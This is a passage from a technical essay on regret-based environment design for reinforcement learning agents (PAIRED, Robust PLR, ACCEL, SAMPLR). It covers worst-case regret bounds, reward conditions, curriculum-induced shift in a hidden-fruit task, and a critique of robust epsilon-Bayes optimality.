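The original PLR also trained on the newly drawn mazes. Jiang and colleagues show why discarding that experience helps in theory. If a share p of training uses replayed levels and the rest uses random ones, the agent at equilibrium is partly optimizing for random levels. For returns between 0 and 1, its worst-case regret can exceed the minimax value by as much as 2(1 − p). At p = ½ this limit is 1, which is no constraint because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. But an excess does occur in an example they construct with p = ½, where the minimax regret is 0.50 and an agent at equilibrium has a regret of almost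 0.75. The agent gives up return on two exceptional levels to do slightly better on many ordinary ones. Training only on replayed levels sets p to 1 and removes the excess.

Robust PLR can only keep mazes that random search finds. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds an editing step to Robust PLR. After the agent has trained on a maze from the buffer, the algorithm makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. It then runs the agent in the edited maze without updating the policy, and keeps the maze if its estimated regret is high. Training starts with empty rooms, and complicated mazes build up through many small edits.

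This assumes that mazes a few edits apart have similar regret. The assumption can't hold everywhere, because a single block in a narrow corridor can cut off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. Such an edit does little harm, since the maze gets a low score and never enters the buffer. A bigger problem would be a kind of maze with high regret but no high-regret neighbours, because small edits would find it only by luck.

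### How the trained agents transferred

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on unseen mazes designed by hand. The PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at a labyrinth and 18% at a harder maze. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomization failed every time. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per run.

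A year later, Jiang and colleagues got much worse results for PAIRED. They allowed every method 25 blocks and trained each for 250 million steps. Averaged over eight test mazes, the return was 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.4 for domain randomization, 0.5 for the original PLR and 0.6 for Robust PLR. They also note that in the 2020 comparison, the domain randomization baseline could place only 25 blocks, while the PAIRED generator could place 50. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED again did worse than domain randomization, whose agents could solve almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps.

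This considerably weakens the 2020 evidence. The random mazes had almost no long walls, yet agents trained on those with enough blocks could find their way around proper mazes. The 2021 results support selecting levels by estimated regret, but not PAIRED's method of generating them.

The same pattern appeared in a car-racing game. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on randomly shaped tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. PAIRED's generator exploited whatever the antagonist did better than the protagonist. The tracks became simpler as training went on, and the protagonist drove poorly even on easy ones. Robust PLR outperformed both domain randomization and the original PLR, with half as many policy updates.

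ACCEL improved on these results in 2022. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents in mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than any in training. The ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time and the Robust PLR agents 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, much as the Robust PLR agents of 2021 had learned to follow the right-hand wall. Following one wall is slow, but it reaches the goal in any maze whose walls are all connected, which helps explain why the skill carried over to much larger mazes.

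None of these experiments measures worst-case regret, which the theory bounds, and a success rate over a few chosen mazes is only another average.

### The bound

What would an equilibrium guarantee? Let Λ be the adversary's distribution over levels, and write R(π, Λ) for the average regret of policy π when levels come from Λ. In an (ε, δ)-equilibrium, two conditions hold:

R(π, Λ) ≤ R(π′, Λ) + ε for every policy π′,

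R(π, Λ) ≥ R(π, Λ′) − δ for every distribution Λ′.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in a few steps that the policy's regret on every level θ is then at most V* + ε + δ:

1. Regret(π, θ) ≤ max over Λ′ of R(π, Λ′), because one of the possible distributions puts all its weight on θ.
2. max over Λ′ of R(π, Λ′) ≤ R(π, Λ) + δ, because the adversary is within δ of its best reply.
3. R(π, Λ) ≤ min over π′ of R(π′, Λ) + ε, because the policy is within ε of its best reply.
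4. min over π′ of R(π′, Λ) ≤ max over Λ′ of [min over π′ of R(π′, Λ′)], because Λ is one of the distributions on the right.
5. max over Λ′ of [min over π′ of R(π′, Λ′)] ≤ V*, because an adversary that commits itself first can't force more regret than one that can see the policy before it chooses.

Joining these together gives

Regret(π, θ) ≤ V* + ε + δ for every level θ.

If V* = 0, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.02, the policy's regret is at most 0.05 in every maze. With a limit of 250 steps, a regret of 0.05 corresponds to reaching the goal about 14 steps later than the best policy. It could also mean failing about one time in twenty in a maze where the reward for success is nearly 1.

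A policy can reach this limit. Suppose its regret is 0.05 in one maze and 0.01 in another, and the adversary presents each half the time. The average regret is 0.03, so with V* = 0 the policy is within 0.03 of its best reply. The adversary could raise the average to 0.05 by always presenting the first maze, so the adversary is within 0.02 of its own best reply.

Unlike the limit of ε/p that follows from a low average regret, this bound doesn't loosen for rare levels. If the policy had a regret of 0.60 in some maze that the adversary almost never presented, the adversary could raise the average regret from 0.03 to 0.60 by always presenting that maze. The pair wouldn't be an equilibrium, because that would require the adversary to gain no more than 0.02 by changing which mazes it presents. This argument doesn't depend on how often a maze appears in deployment.

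The two margins come from different parts of the algorithm, and a small ε is no use without a small δ. An agent has a small ε once it has learned nearly everything it can from its generator's mazes. If training levels off at that point, developers might think the agent is robust when in fact the generator has stopped producing mazes that expose its weaknesses.

### When an equilibrium policy solves every solvable maze

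Papers on environment design often state the guarantee more simply. Parker-Holder and colleagues, for example, write that a student at equilibrium could solve every solvable environment. This claim is a corollary of the regret bound, and it holds only under conditions on the rewards that Dennis and colleagues set out in 2020.

Every achievable return must count as either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max. The worst success must be worth more than the best failure. Call the gap between them C = S_min − F_max. The spread within each class must be smaller than this gap:

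S_max − S_min < C and F_max − F_min < C.

Finally, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. Under these conditions, a minimax regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels.

A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret of at most S_max − S_min on those levels and at most F_max − F_min on the others. Both bounds are below C = S_min − F_max, so V* is also below C. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it can't be a minimax regret policy. The same argument works for an approximate equilibrium as long as V* + ε + δ is less than C.

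The mazes used in the experiments don't meet these conditions. The reward for success ranges from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, and the reward for failure is 0. The gap C is therefore only 0.1.

Suppose two mazes, X and Y, look the same from the starting position. A slow search, such as following one wall, finds the goal after 200 steps in X and 225 in Y. A direct route reaches the goal in X after 25 steps, but in Y it leads the wrong way and the agent runs out of time. The agent can only follow one of these plans or choose between them at random. The last column gives the share of episodes in Y in which the equilibrium policy fails.

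| Reward | Slow search, X | Slow search, Y | Direct route, X | Direct route, Y | Failures in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 0.9 M/T, or 0 for failure | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0 | 77% |
| 1 − 0.9 M/T, or 0.25 for failure | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 − 0.4 M/T, or 0 for failure | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 for any success, or 0 for failure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

With the reward used in the experiments, the slow search has a regret of 0.63 in X because it takes a long time. The direct route has a regret of 0.19 in Y, where even the best policy earns little. The equilibrium policy takes the direct route 77% of the time, which makes its regret about 0.15 in both mazes. It therefore usually fails in Y, even though a policy that solves both mazes is available.

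If the designers set the reward for running out of time at 0.25, the rewards for success and failure overlap, because failing in Y now earns more than the 0.19 for a slow success. The direct route then has zero regret in both mazes, so V* is 0 and the bound holds. The agent never reaches the goal in Y, but that is optimal under these rewards.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* mentions only the requirement that no failure receive more reward than the worst success. The top row of the table meets this requirement, but the agent still fails in Y most of the time, so the limits on the spread are necessary too.

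With the reward 1 − 0.4 M/T, a success earns between 0.6 and 1, so successes differ by at most 0.4, while even the lowest success beats a failure by 0.6. If the agent has to commit to one plan, minimax regret now selects the slow search, as the corollary implies. An agent that can randomize lowers its worst regret from 0.28 to about 0.19 by taking the direct route in 30% of episodes, but in Y it fails in those episodes. The corollary doesn't cover this policy, because its expected return in Y is about 0.45, which is neither a success nor a failure. This matters because an equilibrium often requires randomizing, as it did for the robot with the broken lamp.

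Giving every success the same reward removes the difficulty. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy that solves every solvable maze has zero regret everywhere, so V* = 0, and any policy with zero regret must also succeed every time. At the approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.02, the agent fails in at most 5% of episodes in any solvable maze. However, equal rewards eliminate the speed bonus, and with it the generator's reason to start with easy mazes. A developer could instead keep a very small bonus, which would weaken both that incentive and the difficulty.

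### What the proof assumes

The proof uses exact regret, whereas PAIRED, Robust PLR and ACCEL all estimate it. It also assumes that the policy and adversary are already near equilibrium, and Dennis et al. and Jiang et al. both say that training is not guaranteed to reach that point. If V* is large, an agent can satisfy the bound without performing well.

The game must also have an equilibrium, and a finite game always has an exact one. Mazes on a fixed grid with a time limit form a finite game, but the racing tracks form an infinite one because their shapes vary continuously. In an infinite game, the value the policy can guarantee may differ from the value the adversary can force. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this difference the minimax gap, and an (ε, δ)-equilibrium can exist only if ε + δ is at least as large as the gap. If such an equilibrium exists, the bound still holds, because step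 5 doesn't need the two values to be equal.

The remaining assumption is that the adversary can choose any level in the set. In the proof, δ measures how far the adversary's regret falls short of the regret on the worst maze, so δ may be large if the adversary can't produce that maze. A generator with 25 blocks can't build a maze that needs 40. The adversary in Robust PLR has to choose from a buffer that random search fills. Even if every one of the 250 million training steps had produced a new random maze with 50 blocks, the chance that any of them had two parallel single-gap walls would be below 1%. A buffer that kept the best mazes it saw would therefore almost certainly contain none of this kind.

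*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) examines this limit in mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can ignore both. In a few, the door blocks every path to the goal, so the agent has to fetch the key first. These may be the hardest mazes to learn. Replay methods usually beat trained generators in small environments, but they failed in the larger ones, where random search seldom finds the difficult layouts. The paper therefore returns to a trained generator, which builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. This lets the algorithm reward the generator throughout the episode instead of once at the end. The algorithm performed substantially better than the replay methods in the larger mazes.

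## The hidden fruit: when worst-case training changes the probabilities a policy learns

An agent trained mostly on difficult mazes can still handle an easy one, because it sees the walls and acts on them. But when levels differ in something the agent can't observe before it has to act, it has to rely on how often each possibility came up in training, and an adversary that chooses the levels changes those frequencies.

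Jiang and colleagues built a task called Stochastic Fruit Choice around this problem. The agent crosses up to eight rooms and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Eating either fruit ends the episode. Each level has one correct fruit, and nothing in the level shows which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana and 0 for the wrong fruit. The apple is correct on 70% of levels.

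Just reaching the fruit is difficult. The task runs on the computer game NetHack, and the agent has to learn to kick open the locked doors between rooms, which takes a random number of kicks. Kicking a stone wall by mistake reduces the agent's health and can eventually kill it. If it hasn't eaten anything after 250 steps, the episode ends.

### Which fruit to eat

Once the agent reaches the last room, its only choice is the probability x of eating the apple. Ignoring the discount factor, its expected return is 3x in levels where the apple is correct and 10(1 − x) in levels where the banana is. Its regret is 3(1 − x) and 10x, respectively.

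| | Average return | Regret, apple correct | Regret, banana correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the apple | 2.10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always the banana | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |
| Apple with probability 3/13 | 2.79 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The policy with the highest average reward always eats the banana. The banana is wrong 70% of the time, but its expected reward is 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the alternative. The minimax-regret policy randomizes so that its expected regret is the same whether the banana is right or wrong. If x is the probability of not eating the banana, then 3(1 − x) = 10x, so x = 3/13 and the worst-case regret is 30/13, or about 2.31.

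At equilibrium, the adversary makes the apple correct with probability 10/13, about 77%. Either fruit then has an expected return of 30/13, so the agent gains nothing by changing x.

The smallest ε that any policy can meet on both kinds of level is therefore 2.31, more than three-quarters of the best average return. As with the broken lamp, no policy can meet a small ε on every level. The minimax policy gives up 7% of the average return here, less than the 15% the robot gave up.

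The minimax policy also depends on the agent being allowed to randomize. An agent that had to pick one fruit permanently would pick the banana, since its worst regret is 3 and the apple's is 10, and the two criteria would then agree. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, makes the same comparison for a planner who must choose between two treatments without knowing how people would have done under the one they didn't get. One of his examples is the sentencing of young offenders in Utah, where success means no new offence within two years. Confining everyone has a worst regret of 0.45, and confining no one has a worst regret of 0.55. By his formula, confining 55% of offenders would lower the worst regret to about 0.25. He notes that a planner may not be able to do this, because laws or norms can require the same treatment for everyone.

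### When a shift in the levels matters

A curriculum is the changing selection of levels that an algorithm trains an agent on. Curriculum-induced covariate shift is Jiang and colleagues' term for the mismatch between that selection and the levels the agent meets in deployment. Some mismatch is unavoidable because a curriculum works by showing some levels more often than others. It becomes a problem when, after some history, the best policy for the training levels differs from the best policy for the true prior.

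To see when this happens, write the value of a policy after a history τ as an average over the levels the agent might be on:

V(π | τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ)

P(θ | τ) = P(θ) P(τ | θ) / Σ P(θ′) P(τ | θ′)

The value on a known level, V(π | τ, θ), doesn't depend on how often that level occurs. Neither does P(τ | θ), the likelihood of the history on that level. The curriculum changes only P(θ), which it replaces with its own distribution Λ(θ).

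If only one level θ\* could have produced the history, every other term in the denominator is zero. What remains is P(θ\*) P(τ | θ\*) divided by itself, which is 1. Replacing P with Λ leaves this result unchanged, so the best action is the same under both distributions. (The 2022 derivation sets the likelihood on the true level to 1, which Jiang's thesis corrects to any value above zero. The correction matters in a game like this one, where doors open after a random number of kicks and any particular history is unlikely even on its own level.)

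This argument holds only if Λ(θ\*) is above zero. If the curriculum never presents a level that occurs in deployment, the fraction becomes 0/0 and the training objective does not constrain what the agent does on that level. Jiang and colleagues assume that the two distributions have the same support. This is a substantial assumption when the adversary seeks regret, because at equilibrium the adversary may present only the levels with the highest regret.

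In the fruit task, the likelihoods cancel instead, leaving only the prior, because every history before the final bite is equally likely whether the apple or the banana is correct. An agent trained on levels where the apple is correct 80% of the time therefore learns to act on a probability of 0.8. At that probability, the apple is worth 2.4 and the banana 2.0, so the agent learns to eat the apple. In deployment, that policy earns 2.1 per fruit, while eating the banana would have earned 3.0.

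The correct fruit is an aleatoric parameter, meaning a feature of the level that the agent's history leaves uncertain. If a sign in the fifth room showed which fruit was correct, the parameter would be aleatoric only until the agent reached that room. Jiang and colleagues also count a parameter as aleatoric if the agent could learn it only with a lot of effort, such as by taking a long detour to reach the sign.

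A shift in an aleatoric parameter doesn't always change the best action. An agent in the first room may not know how many rooms lie ahead, but it should kick the door open regardless, so a curriculum can vary the room count freely. The fruit probabilities can also change, within a limit. The banana remains the better choice as long as the apple is correct in fewer than 10/13 of the training levels. A curriculum could therefore cut the apple's share from 70% to 10% without changing the best choice, but raising it to 78% would make the apple the better choice.

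The discussion so far concerns the best policy for a given distribution, but trained agents fall short of that. An agent may do badly on levels it could easily recognise because it seldom trained on them. *DRED* (2024) describes a loss from distribution shift in the game Miner. An agent trained with adaptive sampling had scores on its own selection of levels that matched those of an agent that sampled levels uniformly, but its scores over the whole training set were lower. Giving it more training levels didn't raise its test scores. The paper measures this loss separately, as a "shift-induced gap", because the usual comparison of training and test scores misses it. That comparison had made the adaptive agent look better, since its training scores had fallen towards its test scores.

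### Redrawing the fruit

Each level in Robust PLR's buffer specifies which fruit is correct, so which levels the algorithm replays also determines how often the apple is correct.

The simplest remedy is to stop the algorithm from choosing the correct fruit. Each time it picks a level, the simulator keeps the rooms but redraws the correct fruit, choosing the apple with probability 0.7. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. The algorithm can still move from short levels to long ones as the agent improves, but each fruit is correct with its true probability.

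Redrawing the fruit at every visit also changes what regret can mean for a stored level. The level is now a set of rooms with an uncertain fruit at the end, and no policy can average more than 3.0 there. An agent that crosses the rooms and eats the banana achieves this average in every layout, so its regret relative to that maximum can be zero everywhere. The adversary can no longer raise regret by changing the odds of a guess.

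With naive grounding, the algorithm can't give the agent extra practice with rare values of the hidden parameter. That does no harm here, because the correct fruit affects only the last reward, and an agent learns to kick doors equally well whichever fruit is correct. The limitation matters when the hidden parameter affects what happens along the way, as ice does on a road. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues developed a method that corrects the agent's updates while letting the algorithm choose levels freely.

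### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps with domain randomization, Robust PLR, and Robust PLR with naive grounding, running each method ten times. Domain randomization levelled off at an average return of about 1.0, and Robust PLR did worst. The grounded version did best. Its agents solved levels with more rooms than the other agents could, and they ate the banana whenever they finished a level. Agents trained with the other two methods never learned to eat the banana consistently.

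Domain randomization had the right probabilities, so its low return has another cause. An agent earns an average of 2.1 to 3.0 per fruit, whatever mixture it eats. A return of 1.0 therefore means that the agent ate a fruit in a third to a half of its episodes and never reached one in the rest. The same calculation applies to Robust PLR, whose return was even lower. Eating the wrong fruit can reduce the return by at most 0.9 per episode, so most of the shortfall from 3.0 must come from failing to cross the rooms.

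A curriculum that varies the fruit can make an agent worse at opening doors. Jiang and colleagues observed that the share of training levels with a correct apple swung widely under Robust PLR, and they argue that the agent could never settle on a choice. When regret is computed exactly, an agent that always eats the banana has regret only on levels where the apple is correct, so the adversary presents those. The agent then switches to the apple, its regret on banana levels rises to 10, and the adversary switches to those levels. It seems plausible that an agent whose reward for the same behaviour keeps changing would also be slow to learn the long walk to the fruit.

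Robust PLR didn't use exact regret, though. It scored levels in this task by how much the agent outperformed its value network's prediction. An agent that always eats the banana beats the prediction when the banana is correct and falls below it when the apple is, so the score is high on levels where the regret is zero and low on levels where the regret is 3. This is nearly the reverse of what the adversary in the theory would do, so the swings may have had a more complicated cause than the cycle.

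Jiang and colleagues also ran the task with the apple correct on 50% and on 30% of levels. Robust PLR was harmed less, and grounding helped less, as the true probability moved away from the break-even point of 10/13. They explain that a small shift in the training levels is enough to reverse the best choice near that point, while further away it takes a large one.

The returns expected at equilibrium follow a different pattern:

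| Apple correct | Always the apple | Always the banana | Minimax mixture | Loss from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.0 | 4.19 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 7.0 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The minimax mixture ignores the true prior and is the same in every row, so its loss compared with choosing the banana grows as the apple becomes less likely to be correct. In the experiment, the damage shrank instead. If Robust PLR had reached the equilibrium, grounding should have helped most at 30%. The experiment is good evidence that an uncontrolled hidden parameter can disrupt training, but much weaker evidence about the policy minimax regret would eventually produce, because the agents don't seem to have come close to it.

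Adaptive curricula may also harm an agent in ways unrelated to probabilities. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied agents trained with Prioritized Level Replay on simulated physics tasks, usually for two billion steps. During training, the networks' weights grew, and in the most complex tasks the value predictions became worse at ranking outcomes. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the network predicts value improved performance, with no change to the rule for choosing levels. The researchers don't claim that adaptive replay causes the deterioration.

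Such deterioration might have contributed to Robust PLR's poor result in the fruit task, but it can't easily explain the whole difference. The grounded agents used the same learning algorithm and replay method, and redrawing the fruit was enough to change the result from worst to best.

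## Driving on black ice: robust epsilon-Bayes optimality defined and tested

Redrawing the fruit did not deprive the agent of useful practice, but ice on a road affects the whole drive. A car may skid when it hits a patch, and an agent can learn to recover only by encountering ice. The other 2022 experiment by Jiang and colleagues deals with this case. They built a training method for it and claim robust ε-Bayes optimality as the method's guarantee.

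### The icy track

The task is the earlier car-racing game with ice added. The agent sees an image of the track from above. It earns 1000/L points for each of the track's L tiles that it reaches and loses 0.1 points per time step, so a quick full lap is worth nearly 1,000 points. Some tiles have black ice, where friction is zero, so the car can neither accelerate nor brake. The image doesn't show the ice.

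Each track has an ice rate q, the probability that any one of its tiles is icy. Under the true prior, q follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, so its mean is 1/16, or 6.25%, and it exceeds a value x with probability (1 − x)¹⁵. The ice rate is above 20% on about 1 track in 28, above 40% on about 1 in 2,100 and above 60% on about 1 in 930,000.

Under naive grounding, which redraws the hidden parameter from the prior on every visit, the agent would therefore rarely see a very icy track. Jiang and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps. If an episode lasts about 125 steps, that is 40,000 episodes, and Robust PLR trains on only half of them. About nine of those 20,000 would have an ice rate above 40%.

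Showing the agent more icy tracks teaches it to expect ice, so it drives too slowly in fair weather. The same problem arose in the fruit task.

### Icy histories with realistic odds

Jiang and colleagues call their solution Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR). The adversary can still choose icy tracks, but the agent learns from outcomes in which ice occurs with its true probability, given what has happened on the drive so far.

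In each training episode, Robust PLR picks a stored track, complete with its ice, and the agent drives along it in the primary simulator. Another copy, the fictitious simulator, supplies the outcomes that the agent learns from. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm copies the exact physical state of the car into the fictitious simulator.
2. It calculates the posterior for the ice rate from the tiles the car has visited, and uses it to redraw the ice on all the tiles the car has not yet reached.
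3. The agent chooses an action, and the fictitious simulator works out the reward and the next state.
4. The agent learns from this result, which Jiang and colleagues call a fictitious transition. Meanwhile the primary simulator moves the car along the original track.

The posterior is easy to calculate. After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ clear ones, it is Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋), so the next tile is icy with probability

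(1 + N₊) / (16 + N₊ + N₋).

At the start of any track, the chance that the next tile is icy is 6.25%. It falls to 2.8% after 20 clear tiles, and rises to 25% after 20 tiles of which eight were icy. So on a very icy track, the agent has no reason to be cautious at first, but has more reason as it meets more ice. Tiles the car has already reached keep their ice, so a skid already under way continues and the agent still gets practice at recovering.

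The learning algorithm measures how much better each step turned out than the agent's value network predicted:

δₜ = r′ₜ + γ V(s′ₜ₊₁) − V(s′ₜ)

Here r′ and s′ are the reward and states from the fictitious simulator. (Jiang and colleagues print the two value terms with their signs reversed and omit γ.) SAMPLR uses the same quantities to estimate regret when it scores a track for replay, so redrawing the ice affects both what the agent learns and which tracks it sees again.

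The method needs a simulator that the developer can reset to any state, and it needs the true prior. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment if the simulator can't be reset, and estimating the prior from samples if it is unknown. They also warn that a biased estimate biases the policy. For example, if the prior describes the demographics of a system's users and gets them wrong, the policy may favour some groups over others.

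Off-Belief Learning, a method for training agents to cooperate, uses a similar idea. Agents that train together can develop private codes, using arbitrary moves to tell each other about the state of the game. Off-Belief Learning prevents this by having each agent learn as if its partners' past moves came from a fixed policy, such as a random one. Jiang and colleagues point out that a level designer is like a partner that makes all its moves before the episode starts. SAMPLR trains the driver as if those moves came from the true prior, so the driver can't infer anything from the designer's choice of track.

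### The definition

The grounded utility of a policy π after a history τ is its expected return, averaged over the levels that the agent might be on:

Ū(π | τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) Ū(π | τ, θ)

P(θ | τ) is the posterior under the true prior, regardless of which levels the adversary selects. Ū(π | τ, θ) is the expected return on level θ when the agent has history τ and continues with π. In Jiang and colleagues' formulation, this return includes the rewards the agent has already received in the episode.

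To judge a policy on a single level, they average its grounded utility over the histories it produces there. Write D(θ, π) for the distribution of those histories. Then

Ū_θ(π) = E[ Ū(π | τ) ], with τ drawn from D(θ, π).

A policy π is robustly ε-Bayes optimal if

Ū_θ(π) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε for every level θ in the support of P and every policy π′.

Ordinary ε-Bayes optimality applies the same margin only to the average return under the prior, whereas the robust version applies it to each level separately. Under the robust version, a shortfall on an unlikely level therefore counts as much as one on a likely level.

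The level θ determines which histories the agent gets, but not their value under the definition. On a track with 50% ice, the agent will usually have a history with many skids. The definition then averages the policy's performance over all the tracks that could have produced that history, weighted by their posterior probability. It doesn't compare the policy with a driver who knew where the ice was.

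The 2022 definition begins with "a policy π̄ maximizing" Ū_θ and then compares that policy with other policies. Taken literally, this would make the condition trivial, because a maximizer always satisfies it. The condition makes sense if π̄ can be any policy.

At one extreme, the agent can see the level, so each history is possible on only one level and Ū_θ(π) is the policy's score on level θ. The condition then requires regret of at most ε on every level, as it did for the robot with a working lamp. At the other extreme, the histories carry no information about the level, so they have the same distribution on every level and the posterior always equals the prior. Ū_θ(π) is then the average return for every θ, and the condition becomes ordinary ε-Bayes optimality. The robot with the broken lamp can satisfy it with ε = 0 by always taking the corridor, provided the histories stop at the junction,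 before the robot finds out about the door.

Suppose the lamp falls between these extremes. It is dark on 90% of the days when the door is shut and on 2% of the days when the door is open. A dark lamp raises the probability of a shut door from 1% to about 31%. The corridor is then worth 0.69 and the ramp 0.80, so the robot should take the ramp when the lamp is dark and the corridor when it is lit.

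| | Average shortfall | Grounded shortfall, open | Grounded shortfall, shut | Regret, open | Regret, shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the corridor | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.101 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Follow the lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

With ε = 0.01, always taking the corridor is ε-Bayes optimal because the lamp is rarely dark. It isn't robustly ε-Bayes optimal, because on shut days the lamp is usually dark and the robot ignores it. Following the lamp passes both tests, even though it has a regret of 0.08 on shut days, when the lamp is sometimes lit by mistake. The robust criterion allows this regret because it comes from the lamp's errors rather than from ignoring useful information. No policy could get the regret on both levels below about 0.058.

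Robust ε-Bayes optimality keeps the true prior fixed and varies only the level that produces the histories. The name is easy to confuse with minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning, which Buening and colleagues describe as a setting where nature chooses the worst prior.

The name also doesn't seem to have spread much. Jiang repeats the definition and the theorem in his 2023 thesis. Researchers still cite the 2022 paper, for example in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but work on related problems tends to use other terms. Beukman and colleagues call the policy they aim for a BLP policy. Obando-Ceron and colleagues write of "curriculum-induced distribution shift", but they mean that the training levels keep changing as the agent learns, which can happen even if nobody has a particular deployment distribution in mind.

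### Theorem 1 and its conditions

Jiang and colleagues' theorem is about a policy π\* that faces an adversary. The adversary presents the levels that maximize the policy's worst-case regret, and D̂ is the distribution of histories that the policy produces on them. If π\* is within ε of the best possible grounded utility on D̂, the theorem concludes that it is robustly ε-Bayes optimal. Let β be a policy that maximizes grounded utility after every history. The proof consists of two inequalities:

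Ū_θ(β) − Ū_θ(π\*) ≤ Ū_D̂(β) − Ū_D̂(π\*) ≤ ε for every level θ

The right-hand inequality restates the premise, so the argument depends on the left-hand one, which means that no level has a larger shortfall than the levels the adversary chose. Jiang and colleagues justify it by pointing out that the adversary maximizes regret, but that isn't enough, at least if "regret" has its usual meaning.

Suppose the delivery robot works at a north site, where the lamp is broken, and a south site, where it works. At the north site the robot always takes the corridor. At the south site it follows policy A, which takes the ramp only one time in four when the lamp is dark. Its regret behind a shut door is 0.80 in the north and 0.60 in the south, so an adversary that maximizes ordinary regret always presents the north site with the door shut. On those histories the robot is already acting optimally, because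 the corridor is the best choice for a robot that can't see the door. The theorem's premise therefore holds with ε = 0, but at the south site the robot falls 0.60 short on a level where it could have read the lamp. (This counterexample isn't from the 2022 paper.)

An adversary that maximized the shortfall in grounded utility would avoid this mistake. The shortfall is 0 in the north and 0.60 in the south, so it would present the south. SAMPLR is closer to this adversary than the theorem's wording suggests, because it scores tracks using fictitious transitions.

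The same distinction affects another of Jiang and colleagues' claims, that SAMPLR, like Robust PLR, minimizes worst-case regret at equilibrium. In the fruit task, where SAMPLR amounts to naive grounding, its best policy always eats the banana. That policy has a worst-case regret of 3, compared with 2.31 for the minimax mixture. The claim holds for the shortfall in grounded utility, but not for ordinary regret when levels are hidden.

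The adversary's reply also has to be exact. If it falls short of the best reply by δ, the bound becomes ε + δ. In the driving experiment, the replay rule wouldn't have been exact even with perfect estimates of regret. It gave only 30% weight to a track's score and 70% to the time since the track was last scored, which keeps scores from going out of date. Suppose the worst track has a shortfall of 0.10, where a full lap is worth 1, and the tracks that the age rule picks average 0.02. Even if the score rule always picks the worst track, the average shortfall is 0.044. The adversary could raise it to 0.10 by presenting only the worst track, so δ is 0.056.

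The theorem also relies on the earlier assumption that the adversary's levels and the true prior have the same support, and both directions of that assumption now matter. If the adversary presents something impossible under the prior, the resulting history has probability zero, so the posterior needed to value it is undefined.

### A door that isn't worth opening

The remaining condition concerns which policy's histories the theorem uses. In the definition, Ū_θ(π) uses the histories that π produces, and Ū_θ(π′) uses those that π′ produces. The comparison can therefore count information that an agent has good reason not to gather. This objection and the example below do not come from Jiang and colleagues.

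An agent stands in front of a closed door. Opening it carries a penalty of 0.1. On one level in a hundred, there is a prize worth 1 behind the door, and on the others there is nothing. Opening the door has an expected return of 0.01 × 1 − 0.1 = −0.09 and leaving it shut has a return of 0, so leaving it shut is Bayes optimal.

On the level with the prize, using histories of complete episodes, a rival policy opens the door and sees the prize, so its history rules out every other level. Its grounded utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The Bayes-optimal policy leaves the door shut and learns nothing, so its grounded utility is 0. By the definition as written, it falls 0.9 short of the rival.

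The definition wrongly credits the rival for a lucky guess, because it values the gamble only after the rival has won it. Before the rival opened the door, the gamble was worth −0.09 on every level, since nothing yet distinguished the levels.

This also breaks the theorem as stated. SAMPLR would redraw the prize with probability 0.01 until the agent opened the door, so the agent would learn to leave it shut. That is exactly optimal on every history the agent produces, so the premise holds with ε = 0. The theorem then implies that the shortfall on the prize level is at most 0, but it is 0.9 under the printed definition. In the proof, the left-hand side compares two policies on different histories, but the right-hand side compares them on the same histories if D̂ is fixed.

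The problem extends beyond the door example. If the histories cover complete episodes and show all the rewards, the grounded utility after each history is the return the agent received. Averaged over a level, this is the policy's ordinary score, so the definition reduces to requiring ordinary regret of at most ε on every level. In the door example, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret opens the door nine times in ten. If the histories stop before the agent has seen anything, the definition reduces to ordinary ε-Bayes optimality. Jiang and colleagues refer to "initial trajectories" but don't specify where they stop.

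A natural repair is to hold the histories fixed. Draw them all from the policy under test, and let the rival take over from each one:

gap(θ) = E[ Ū(β | τ) − Ū(π\* | τ) ], with τ drawn from D(θ, π\*)

The policy passes if its gap is at most ε on every level in the support. Comparing the policy with β is enough, because no other policy does better than β after any history. In the door example, the rival now starts from the closed door without knowing what is behind it, so leaving the door shut has a gap of 0.

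With this definition, the proof works. If the adversary's average gap is within δ of the largest one it could get, then for every level θ

gap(θ) ≤ (average gap on the adversary's levels) + δ ≤ ε + δ.

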